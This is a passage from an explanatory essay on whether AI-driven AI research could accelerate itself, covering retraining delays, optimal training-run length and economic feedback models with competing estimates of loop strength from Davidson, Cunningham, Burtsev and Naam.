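In the worked example, the agent stopped gaining from its scaffold after about 20 weeks and had to wait for a new model. How much AI research can avoid slow feedback depends on how long these waits last and whether better AI researchers can shorten them.

### What only training can change

A scaffold can give a model a new tool, a reminder to check for common mistakes, or a paper it has never read. How the model uses these depends on its weights, so some improvements do little for an AI researcher until developers train a model with them.

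New data is the simplest example of an improvement that requires retraining. An agent can look up a single paper when it needs it, but fluency in code comes from reading millions of pages of it. A new objective, meaning a different way of scoring the model during training, doesn't improve a finished model because its weights no longer change. A new architecture changes how the weights combine in the calculation, so the old weights usually don't fit and developers have to start again from random ones.

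Most gains in judgement also seem to come from new models. Developers can add advice about choosing experiments to a prompt, but the improvement in Anthropic's test of suggested next steps came from replacing one model with another. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a similar jump on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers. An unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5, which came out after Mythos Preview, scored 50.3%, so newer models aren't always better at research.

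Developers can make some of these changes to a model they already have, by adding data or changing the objective in post-training. They may use fine-tuning (here, a short period of further training on chosen examples) or a longer period of reinforcement learning. A new architecture usually requires pretraining from scratch.

People still do a larger share of the work in retraining a model than in editing its scaffold. A November 2026 METR report on AI research at Anthropic concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

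### From a discovery to a successor at work

Suppose an agent discovers an architecture that needs half as much computing power to learn the same things. AI companies seldom publish dates for individual improvements, so a timeline for this one has to combine figures from several projects.

The first tests may take only two days, like those Karpathy's agent ran on a small model. Tests on larger models take longer, partly because other work uses the same chips. Developers then have to wait for the next large training run to use the new architecture, because they can't easily change a model's architecture halfway through pretraining.

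Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, estimates that pretraining a leading model takes about three months. Developers then have to finish post-training and test the model.

The public may wait longer still. OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024 and released it 12 weeks later, while o3 took almost 17 weeks, according to a reader's comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*. But a company's own researchers don't have to wait for a release. The Indian Express attributes the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic to unreleased models. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, and its test score appears in a risk report that covers events only up to 15 July, so Anthropic seems to have tested it within days of the end of training, or even before.

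If the larger tests take two months, the wait for a run takes three, pretraining takes three, and post-training and internal testing take one, the architecture reaches a working AI researcher after about nine months. Only the pretraining figure comes from a published estimate; the others are assumptions. Cutting the agent's first tests from two days to two hours would still leave the total at about nine months, while starting large runs more often would save much more time.

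### Why training runs have a longest useful length

Epoch AI found that training time grew about 40% per year across 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

This can't continue indefinitely, because a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, used this argument to estimate that training runs would stay shorter than 14–15 months. A simple version assumes that developers fix their methods at the start of a run and want the best possible model by a deadline T. A run of length L then starts at time T − L, and its effective compute is proportional to:

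L × e^(g(T − L))

Here g is the yearly rate at which better hardware and algorithms increase what a given budget can achieve. A longer run has more time to train but has to start earlier, with worse hardware and algorithms. The two effects balance when the length of the run, L, equals 1/g.

Epoch AI now estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, while the computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, so the best length, 1/g, is 0.71 years. That matches Epoch AI's answer of 8.6 months, which has a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months because the growth rates are uncertain.

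With a deadline two years away, a developer who trained for the full two years would get less than half the effective compute of one who waited 15.4 months and then trained for 8.6. On current trends, frontier training runs will reach the length limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Extrapolating back from May 2027 gives run lengths of about four months in March 2025, close to Davidson's figure, and about seven months in November 2026.

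The formula also implies that faster research makes long runs less attractive. If algorithms became 9 times as efficient each year instead of 3, the best run length would fall to 4.8 months. If they became twice as efficient every month, it would fall to about six weeks. Developers would have a reason to shorten their runs even if no one planned for a faster feedback loop. So far, however, the measured trend has been toward longer runs.

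The simple version doesn't account for developers adding newly acquired chips during a run, which Epoch AI notes is probably possible with some engineering effort. Epoch AI also assumes smooth progress, though it doesn't expect sudden breakthroughs to change the conclusion much.

### How often new models appear

Companies release models more often than one might expect from the length of these runs. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5. *Over eight months of progress in two* covers the next step, from Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 to the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April.

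Release dates are a poor guide to pretraining, though, because a company can release several models that share the same pretraining, and it can also pretrain a model and never release it. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, claimed in 2024 that Anthropic had pretrained Claude 3.5 Opus without releasing it. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, which quotes the claim, Anthropic used the large model to generate training data and help score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, outsiders saw only the smaller model, which was cheaper to run, and not the most capable model, which had helped train it.

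According to The Indian Express, METR's investigation found when three unreleased Anthropic models finished training: Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. These gaps of roughly one to two months suggest that Anthropic's staff, and the agents they supervise, can get a new model several times a year.

It doesn't show that Anthropic can pretrain a model in one or two months. All three could have come from the same pretrained model, with different or additional post-training, or from separate pretraining runs that overlapped. If each run took three months, the company would need two or three under way at any time, sharing its chips, to finish one every five or six weeks. The Indian Express says that Anthropic built the models over the past six months, which would leave less than three months for Model 2, but that period could easily leave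 out earlier pretraining.

METR probably knows more than it could publish. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included measures of pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute. But for the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Three new models may also represent fewer than three turns of the feedback loop. If Model 3 took three months to train, its training began in May or June, before Model 2 was finished. Model 2 could then have helped with the later stages of Model 3's training, but not with its architecture or most of the decisions about its pretraining data. Overlapping runs can produce new models more often, and they shorten the wait for the next run to begin, but each discovery can still take many months to be incorporated into a model.

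### Chips and data centres

The loops that provide more hardware are slower than the software loop. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. It predicts that the software loop will have the shortest lag, which comes from training new models, and that the chip production loop will have the longest, because it requires new factories.

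The lead time for computing power, from the decision to expand until the chips are running, also seems to grow with project size. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power at the time, growing about 2.2-fold per year. At this rate the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

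This delay applies to a company's total supply of chips. Training runs could keep growing faster for a while if the company shifted chips to them from other uses.

In the table below, the whole cycle runs from the start of the search for an improvement until the improved system or new hardware is in use for research. Figures marked as rough estimates show only the likely order of magnitude.

| Loop | Slowest step | Whole cycle | Basis |
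|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or scaffold edit | Testing the new version | Minutes to days | Measured: the Darwin Gödel Machine produced and tested a new agent about every four hours |
| Fine-tuning | Preparing the examples and checking the result | Days to weeks | Rough estimate |
| Reinforcement learning | Generating and scoring attempts | Weeks to months | Rough estimate |
| Pretraining | The training run, about 3 months in 2025 | 6 months to 2 years | Estimated: run length from Forethought; whole cycle from the timeline above and the usual gap between frontier models |
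| Chip design | Completing, testing and manufacturing the chip | 2 to 4 years | Rough estimate |
| Data-centre construction | Obtaining power, buildings and chips | 1 to several years | Rough estimate; Epoch AI estimates that a tenfold larger scale adds about a year |

Only the first row gives a measured speed for a complete loop. A change to a working AI researcher might need more testing than a change to those coding agents.

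### Spending a better algorithm on a faster run

Davidson asks whether these delays would stop a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI does all AI research and software progress keeps accelerating. Amdahl's law suggests they would, because training runs of a fixed length would eventually take up nearly all of the cycle.

His answer is that developers can use some of their progress to shorten the training itself. Suppose that a cycle consists of 200 days of research followed by a 100-day training run. When training becomes twice as efficient, the developer has two options:

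- It can train for 100 days again and get a better model, with twice as much effective training compute.
- It can train an equally capable model in 50 days.

The second option doesn't produce a better model, but it shortens the cycle. Suppose the AI researchers have meanwhile become fast enough to do the 200 days of research in 100. With a 100-day run, the cycle falls from 300 days to 200, which makes it 1.5 times as fast. With a 50-day run, it falls to 150 days, which makes it twice as fast. If a developer never shortened its runs, every cycle would take at least 100 days, however fast the research became.

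Davidson estimates that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of research doubles. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Retraining adds one more doubling, which developers use to halve the length of the training run. Each doubling of the pace therefore takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, or about 20% more software progress.

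In the example, the cycle falls from 300 days to 150 after six doublings and to 75 after twelve. Ten of the twelve doublings made the models more capable, and the other two made training faster.

Retraining slows acceleration most in the most extreme scenarios, where the feedback is strongest. If research would otherwise become twice as fast after every doubling, the extra doubling that retraining requires means that acceleration takes twice as much progress. If it would otherwise take ten doublings, the extra one adds only 10%.

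### Where the result is less reassuring

The 20% figure assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs all along. Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which they haven't. In that model, AI takes over the research suddenly, just after a 100-day training run, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. He calculated how long capability would take to become infinite. In reality some other limit would stop it first, so the useful result is the comparison between the columns.

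| Software doublings needed for research to go twice as fast | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, after a 100-day run | Months with retraining, after a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process take more than three times as long after a 100-day run, but only about twice as long after a 30-day run. The last row also assumes that software improves faster at the start, so it is extreme in two ways.

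In the spreadsheet, half of the computing power goes to searching for better algorithms, and the other half goes to training the same model further with whatever algorithms are available, rather than starting a new one from scratch. Because the model already has 100 days of training, its total effective training compute grows only 1.6-fold in the first 60 days and 2.5-fold in the first 100. Growth speeds up as better algorithms make each day of training add more effective compute.

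Reusing the old weights is convenient when the data or objectives change, but a new architecture usually needs new weights. A developer that had to start over each time might therefore wait longer than estimated in the spreadsheet. However, the version without retraining devotes all its computing power to research, so some of the difference between the columns may come from that extra computing power rather than from avoiding the wait.

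The 20% calculation assumes that research and training happen one after the other. Researchers keep working while a model trains, so the real delay should be smaller. Davidson also leaves out improvements that need no new pretraining, such as better prompts, better tools and quantization, which stores the weights with less precision so that the model runs with less compute. Eth and Davidson treat months of training as a bottleneck that developers may be able to work around. But the scaffold experiments suggest that at least some improvements made without new pretraining run out until a better model arrives.

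The most important assumption is probably that training can be spread over enough chips. If halving training compute doesn't halve training time, developers can't use better algorithms to shorten the cycle, and Davidson accepts that retraining could then slow progress much more.

The delay would matter even if the feedback was strong. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a loop in which an improvement raises research productivity only after a delay τ. He uses R for how strongly one improvement leads to further ones, after allowing for the increasing difficulty of research. When R is above 1, small improvements grow from cycle to cycle. However fast the research becomes, they can't grow at a yearly rate higher than:

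ln R / τ

With R = 2 and a delay of nine months, an improvement can at most double every nine months, a factor of 2.5 per year. Cutting the delay to four and a half months would raise this limit to 6.3. More research at the same delay would bring growth closer to the limit but could not raise it, so developers' ability to shorten the delay has to be assessed separately from the number of AI researchers they can run.

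### Training runs and clinical trials

Like a clinical trial, a training run can take months, cost a great deal and hold up later work. But a better training algorithm can shorten the next run, because the run is a calculation that the algorithm performs, whereas a better drug doesn't make a one-year trial finish sooner. The three months that a model takes to train today are therefore a poor guide to how long an equally capable model will take in a few years.

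The comparison is less favourable to AI research when developers want a more capable model every time. They can use a gain in efficiency to shorten the training run or to make the model more capable, but they can't use all of it for both. The growth in training time since 2020 suggests that they have mostly chosen capability. Competition might keep them choosing it, since customers can't see how long a training run took but do notice when a model is better.

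The time an algorithm saves also depends on how it saves computing power. Training updates the weights in a long sequence of steps, each of which needs the weights from the one before. If a new algorithm needs half as many steps, the run should take about half as long. If it halves the calculation within each step, the saving may be smaller, because the chips also have to exchange their results before the next step can begin. Adding chips also leaves each one with less to calculate, but they still need time to communicate, and larger batches of data reduce the number of steps only up to a point.

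Reinforcement learning may bring back delays more like those of a laboratory. To learn research, a model has to attempt research tasks, and a better pretraining algorithm doesn't shorten a long experiment inside such a task. If each attempt takes six hours and the model needs 200 rounds of practice, each of which depends on the last, training takes 50 days even with unlimited chips. If each attempt takes three days, training takes 600 days. Developers can overlap the rounds by letting the model learn from attempts that a slightly older version made, or they can train it on shorter tasks and hope that the skill carries over to longer ones. Drug developers face a similar choice when they use an early sign, such as tumour size, instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

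## When feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of research

Shorter training runs let researchers benefit from a discovery sooner, but progress may still slow down. Each improvement leaves one fewer to find, and the remaining ones may take more work. AI research speeds up by itself only if its researchers improve faster than the work gets harder.

### The Jones model

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb compared research effort with its results in several industries. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip at a fairly steady pace for decades, but a doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

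Economists often describe this pattern with a model that Jones published in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. In a simple version, the amount by which algorithmic efficiency improves in a year is:

new progress = c × L^λ × A^φ

Here A is the efficiency reached so far, L is the amount of research labour, c is a constant, and λ and φ are elasticities. If labour rises by 1% and existing efficiency stays fixed, new progress rises by λ%. λ is usually less than 1 because people working in parallel repeat some of each other's work. If existing efficiency rises by 1% and labour stays fixed, new progress changes by φ%. Earlier discoveries can raise φ by making later ones easier, but they can also lower it by leaving only the hard problems.

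The growth rate is new progress divided by A:

growth rate = c × L^λ × A^(φ − 1)

If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, unless somebody adds labour. Suppose that φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same. Once they have doubled efficiency, they make 41% more progress per year than before. A constant growth rate would require 100% more, so the growth rate has fallen to 71% of its original value. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of software and AI algorithms that also put φ below 1.

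### Adding the feedback loop

In Jones's model, research labour comes from outside the research process, because people decide how many researchers to hire. When AI systems do some of the research, better algorithms also add to that labour, because they produce a more capable model from the same training compute.

The strength of this loop is the product of its two steps. If 1% more efficiency makes a model 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises new progress by 0.15%, the loop adds 0.3 to φ. The sum is the total elasticity of new progress to existing efficiency:

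total elasticity = φ + (capability's response to efficiency) × (new progress's response to capability)

When efficiency rises by 1%, new progress has to rise by more than 1% for the growth rate to go up. Acceleration is therefore self-sustaining if the total elasticity exceeds 1.

If φ is 0.5 and the feedback loop adds 0.3, the total is 0.8. Doubling efficiency then multiplies new progress by 2^0.8, or 1.74, and the growth rate by 1.74/2, or 0.87. Without the loop, the growth rate would be multiplied by 0.71, so the feedback helps, but growth still slows. If the loop adds 0.7 instead, the total is 1.2, and doubling efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 1.15. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take if the first takes a year.

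| Doubling | No loop (total 0.5) | Weak loop (total 0.8) | Strong loop (total 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 17 months | 13.8 months | 10.4 months |
| 3rd | 24 months | 15.8 months | 9.1 months |
| 5th | 48 months | 20.9 months | 6.9 months |
| 10th | 272 months | 41.8 months | 3.4 months |

Someone who watched only the first two or three doublings might not notice much difference between the weak loop and the strong one.

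As in Yudkowsky's example of ever-faster computers, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, which in the last column is less than eight years. The formula allows this because it has no delay between a discovery and its effect on the researchers. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, argues that such infinite growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time each loop takes has to shrink rapidly towards zero. A total of 1.2 today doesn't guarantee lasting acceleration, because the elasticities can fall, as they do in a growth spurt.

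### Three factors that researchers can estimate

Researchers can't easily measure φ or λ separately. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine people, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort, and rearrange the condition. New progress now responds to research effort with elasticity λ, so the condition becomes:

φ + λ × (effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to efficiency) > 1

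Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives:

λ/(1 − φ) × (effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to efficiency) > 1

The return to research is λ/(1 − φ), where λ measures how much extra effort helps and 1 − φ measures how quickly research gets harder. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the extra effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty, and the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate the return from historical growth rates. If effort has to grow twice as fast as efficiency, the return is 0.5.

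Effort's response to capability is how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the hardest factor to measure because it depends on which parts of the work AI can do and how much the remaining parts slow the research down.

Capability's response to efficiency is how much a model improves when developers train it with better algorithms on the same chips. Few people outside AI companies can observe this directly. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute, so they can use published data on compute and model scores.

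### The 15% threshold

The calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure capability. Epoch AI computes this single score for each model from many benchmarks. Across models, doubling training compute goes with about 4.5 more points, and tripling it with about 7. In the units of the formula, capability's response to efficiency is 6.5.

One estimate puts the return to research at 1. A 2024 study estimated that pretraining efficiency triples each year, and research effort seems to have grown at about the same rate. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold per year, and the world's supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

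The condition is then 1 × (effort's response to capability) × 6.5 > 1, so effort's response must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, one more ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

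The threshold is this size because companies have had to triple their research effort each year to triple efficiency, which adds seven points of capability. To keep up that pace without more people or chips, they would need those seven points to triple their research effort. Each point would therefore have to raise it by slightly more than 15%, compounded.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported achieving four times as much with AI as without it. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so the gain is about 9% per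 point.

At that rate, a year's worth of algorithmic progress would raise research effort about 1.85-fold instead of threefold. The three factors multiply to about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. For example, if the first 8 of the 16 points had made staff 1.5 times as productive and the last 8 had produced the rest of the fourfold gain, the last 8 would have added about 13% each. The researchers conclude that AI research was not in a self-sustaining acceleration but could enter one soon. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of them say they want to know whether to expect capabilities to grow even faster than they have over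 the past five years.

### How firm the two numbers are

The 9% estimate is probably too high as an average, because Cunningham and colleagues think the self-reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Labour is also only one part of research effort, so a fourfold gain in labour raises effort less than fourfold. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2–4% per point over the same 16 points.

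The threshold is no more certain, because it depends on how quickly algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this rate besides the one they use. The table shows the threshold their formula gives for each of these, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain required per ECI point |
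|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All of training | 2.1 | 7% |

An average gain of 9% would already be above the threshold if the highest estimate is right, but if the lowest is right, the gain would still be below it even if AI became three times as useful. The conclusion that AI research has not reached self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on choosing an estimate from the middle of a wide range.

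Research effort may also be growing more than threefold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because the share was probably still small, and because their figure for efficiency comes from 2024. Including it would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

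Another doubtful assumption is that better algorithms can replace training compute. In a 2025 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved much more for large models than for small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm helps only when developers also have a bigger training run. If the supply of chips then stopped growing, capability would soon stall however good the algorithms became, and its response to efficiency would fall far below 6.5. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to build large models. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for different improvements.

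Some evidence on what extra AI labour adds comes from METR, which gave agents the task of speeding up the training of a small language model, a problem human programmers have worked on for years. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run. People's progress slowed much less as spending on their work rose. The agents' curve comes from a single run, but it is a reason not to assume that a company can double its research effort by running twice as many agents.

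### Returns once AI does all the research

Eth and Davidson consider a later stage, when AI can do every task in AI research and hardware stays fixed. They illustrate the condition with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. These papers make AI more efficient, and each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and doubling the number of AI researchers takes 2 papers the first time. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the next two need 6 and 18. Two researchers write the 6 papers in 3 months, and four write the 18 in 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, so progress speeds up. The turning point is when each doubling needs exactly twice as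 many papers as the last.

Eth and Davidson measure the returns to software research, r, as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. An increase in capability counts as a doubling if it adds as much research output as running twice as many AI researchers would. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

Eth and Davidson take most of their evidence from the period when people did the research. In image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures mostly measure efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raise them to allow for new capabilities and better post-training, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing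 power every year. The final range extends well above and well below the threshold.

Progress that is slowing down can still be very fast. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first takes a month, the first five take about 300 days and make software 32 times better. After the first year, progress would become much slower.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses simulations to estimate how much progress would follow full automation. They assume that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its computing power stays constant. They conclude that AI would have about a 60% chance of making more than three years of progress, at recent rates, within one year, and about a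 20% chance of making more than ten.

Their median value for r is 1.2. They start from the 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it in several steps:

- They double it to 2.8, because a developer can use better training efficiency to build more capable AI researchers and not just cheaper ones.
- They raise it to about 4 to include improvements in post-training and scaffolds.
- They lower it to about 3, because a fixed supply of chips limits experiments.
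- They lower it to about 1.7, because researchers could no longer find easy improvements that work only on larger amounts of hardware.
- They lower it to about 1.2, because they expect returns to get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits.

The evidence for some of these steps is thin. For instance, Davidson and Houlden chose the factor of 2 in the first step as a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without that adjustment, the final value of r would be 0.6, and progress would slow down. They account for this uncertainty by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6 in the simulations, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

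That 60% is different from the 60% in their headline result, which depends much less on acceleration than it might seem. In the simulations, full automation immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more compute. With compute fixed, software must therefore improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of ordinary progress in one year, and twenty times as fast to produce ten. Their range gives a 60% chance that the initial jump alone is larger than sixfold and a 17% chance that it is larger than twentyfold, which is almost the same as the final results. Across the simulations, the runs that speed up after the jump and the runs that slow down seem to roughly cancel out.

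Their median values imply very little acceleration. The total elasticity is 1.05, so the growth rate rises by only 3.5% each time software doubles. Software would have to double about 20 times for the pace of research to double, compared with about five times in Davidson's note on retraining. They also expect returns to fall as software improves, so in the median case progress begins to slow after training efficiency has improved by a few orders of magnitude.

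A one-off jump could still be dramatic, and it might matter more to the people living through it than any later acceleration. But it would come from adding an enormous amount of labour at once. Davidson and Houlden point out that weaker AI systems may find many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives, which would make the jump smaller.

### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

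Burtsev explains why the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether feedback is strong enough. The R in his formula for delayed feedback is a "recursive reproduction number" with a threshold of 1, like the one that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. He defines it as:

R = (research gain from better AI × share of the gain that gets through) / rate at which research gets harder

Suppose an improvement could make research 10% more productive, but only 60% of that gain survives testing, review and training. The improvement also makes the next one 8% harder to find. R is then 6/8, or 0.75, and the effect of the improvement fades over later cycles. If the company tested and reviewed its agents' work more efficiently, so that 90% of the gain survived, R would rise to 9/8, or about 1.1, crossing the threshold of 1 without a more capable model.

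Adding chips or people doesn't change R in Burtsev's basic model. A company that doubles its research budget makes improvements faster but also uses up the easy ones faster. A company with a huge budget and an R of 0.75 can therefore progress faster than a small company with an R of 1.1. When R is only slightly above 1, the extra growth is slow at first and hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

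R can also fall below 1 again when researchers approach the limits of their current methods, until a new approach allows further progress. Companies learn from one another by publishing papers, sharing software and hiring each other's staff. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.6 from their own work, and improvements at each add another 0.5 at the other. Their combined R is 1.1, so AI research as a whole could amplify itself even though neither company would do so alone. Measurements inside a single company might miss this.

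For the same reason, faster progress in 2026 doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the Noahpinion blog. That would be strong evidence of a feedback loop, and the gain per ECI point may have risen since Cunningham and colleagues estimated it. But the threshold depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped adding chips and staff. The same post reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

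### Naam's case for a weak loop

In a September 2026 essay for the same blog, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly and to become able to improve itself autonomously. But he doubts that this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he sees diminishing returns at every step.

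Part of his evidence is that AI can do little alone. At OpenAI, agents working without human intervention completed 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than on average. By contrast, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time at METR coding tasks that take people three hours.

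This is good evidence that benchmarks overstate how well AI can do research independently. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, because an agent that often needs help can still make its supervisor several times more productive, and an agent that works alone all day adds little if good improvements have become very rare.

In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam adds that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with the hardest ones. He thinks these diminishing returns are among the strongest he has examined, though he says the data are limited. Davidson and Houlden already assume similar diminishing returns, since in their median case doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress only 23% faster.

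### Why the estimates disagree

These estimates are easier to compare on a single scale. Eth and Davidson's r, Burtsev's R, and the product of Cunningham and colleagues' three factors all measure the strength of feedback relative to the rising difficulty of research, and all have a threshold of 1. A loop that would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach that threshold is at about 0.1 to 0.2.

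| Estimate | Situation | Strength of the loop (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | People and AI work together, early 2025 to mid-2026 | About 0.56 on average, and rising |
| Eth and Davidson | AI does all the research on fixed hardware | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | The same, soon after full automation | Median 1.2, range 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Naam | Data available in September 2026 | About 0.1 to 0.2 |

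Much of the difference comes from how strongly research effort responds to better AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about 48%. Davidson and Houlden treat a doubling of training efficiency as equivalent to two doublings of the number of AI researchers, because all the researchers are AI systems that improve. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since research effort includes experimental compute, which Davidson and Houlden keep fixed. But the feedback could be too weak to outweigh the rising difficulty of research in 2026 and still become strong enough once AI does nearly all of the work.

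The gap between Naam's estimate and that of Cunningham and colleagues is harder to explain this way, since both use recent data. The gap may arise because little is known about how much AI currently helps research. With the 1.4- to 2-fold gains from METR's survey instead of the fourfold gain, Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a loop that is 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range. Naam also disagrees with Davidson and Houlden about the future, because he thinks strong diminishing returns would remain after full automation.

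All estimates of how hard future research will be also rely on data from a period when the numbers of researchers and chips were both growing rapidly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, says that experts disagree wildly about the outcome, partly because software progress may depend heavily on physical resources such as computing power. The effects of added researchers and added chips are hard to separate in the historical data because no leading AI company has tried to make progress for several years with a fixed number of chips.

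Forecasts can differ because they estimate the chances of different things. Davidson and Houlden assume full automation, so their 60% doesn't include the chance that it arrives late or never. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave 8%. Both groups had to allow for delays in automation as well as weak feedback.

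### What the condition adds to the argument from self-reference

When AI research makes its own researchers more able, the only effect in the formula is that the loop adds to the total elasticity. The loop that adds 0.3 makes every generation of AI researchers better than the last, but progress still slows down unless people supply more labour or chips.

Computer hardware shows that a high return to research is not enough without a strong feedback loop. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the cost of computing power halved about seven times whenever total spending on hardware research doubled, or five times for the graphics chips used in AI. These figures may be somewhat too high, but they are well above most estimates for AI software. Hardware research still needed more and more people, because cheaper transistors did not replace the people who designed the next ones. AI research has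 a more direct loop, but its return is less certain and may be lower. Since φ seems to be below 1, the loop is necessary but not sufficient for acceleration without growing outside inputs.

The bottlenecks of the natural sciences also affect whether feedback outweighs rising difficulty. They limit how much research effort grows as AI becomes more capable, since a more able AI researcher adds little while it waits for something else. Capability gains could increase effort more as AI takes over more of the work from people, but they could also increase it less if AI researchers become so productive that they run out of chips for their experiments.

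## Whether computing power for experiments replaces the laboratory as the limit

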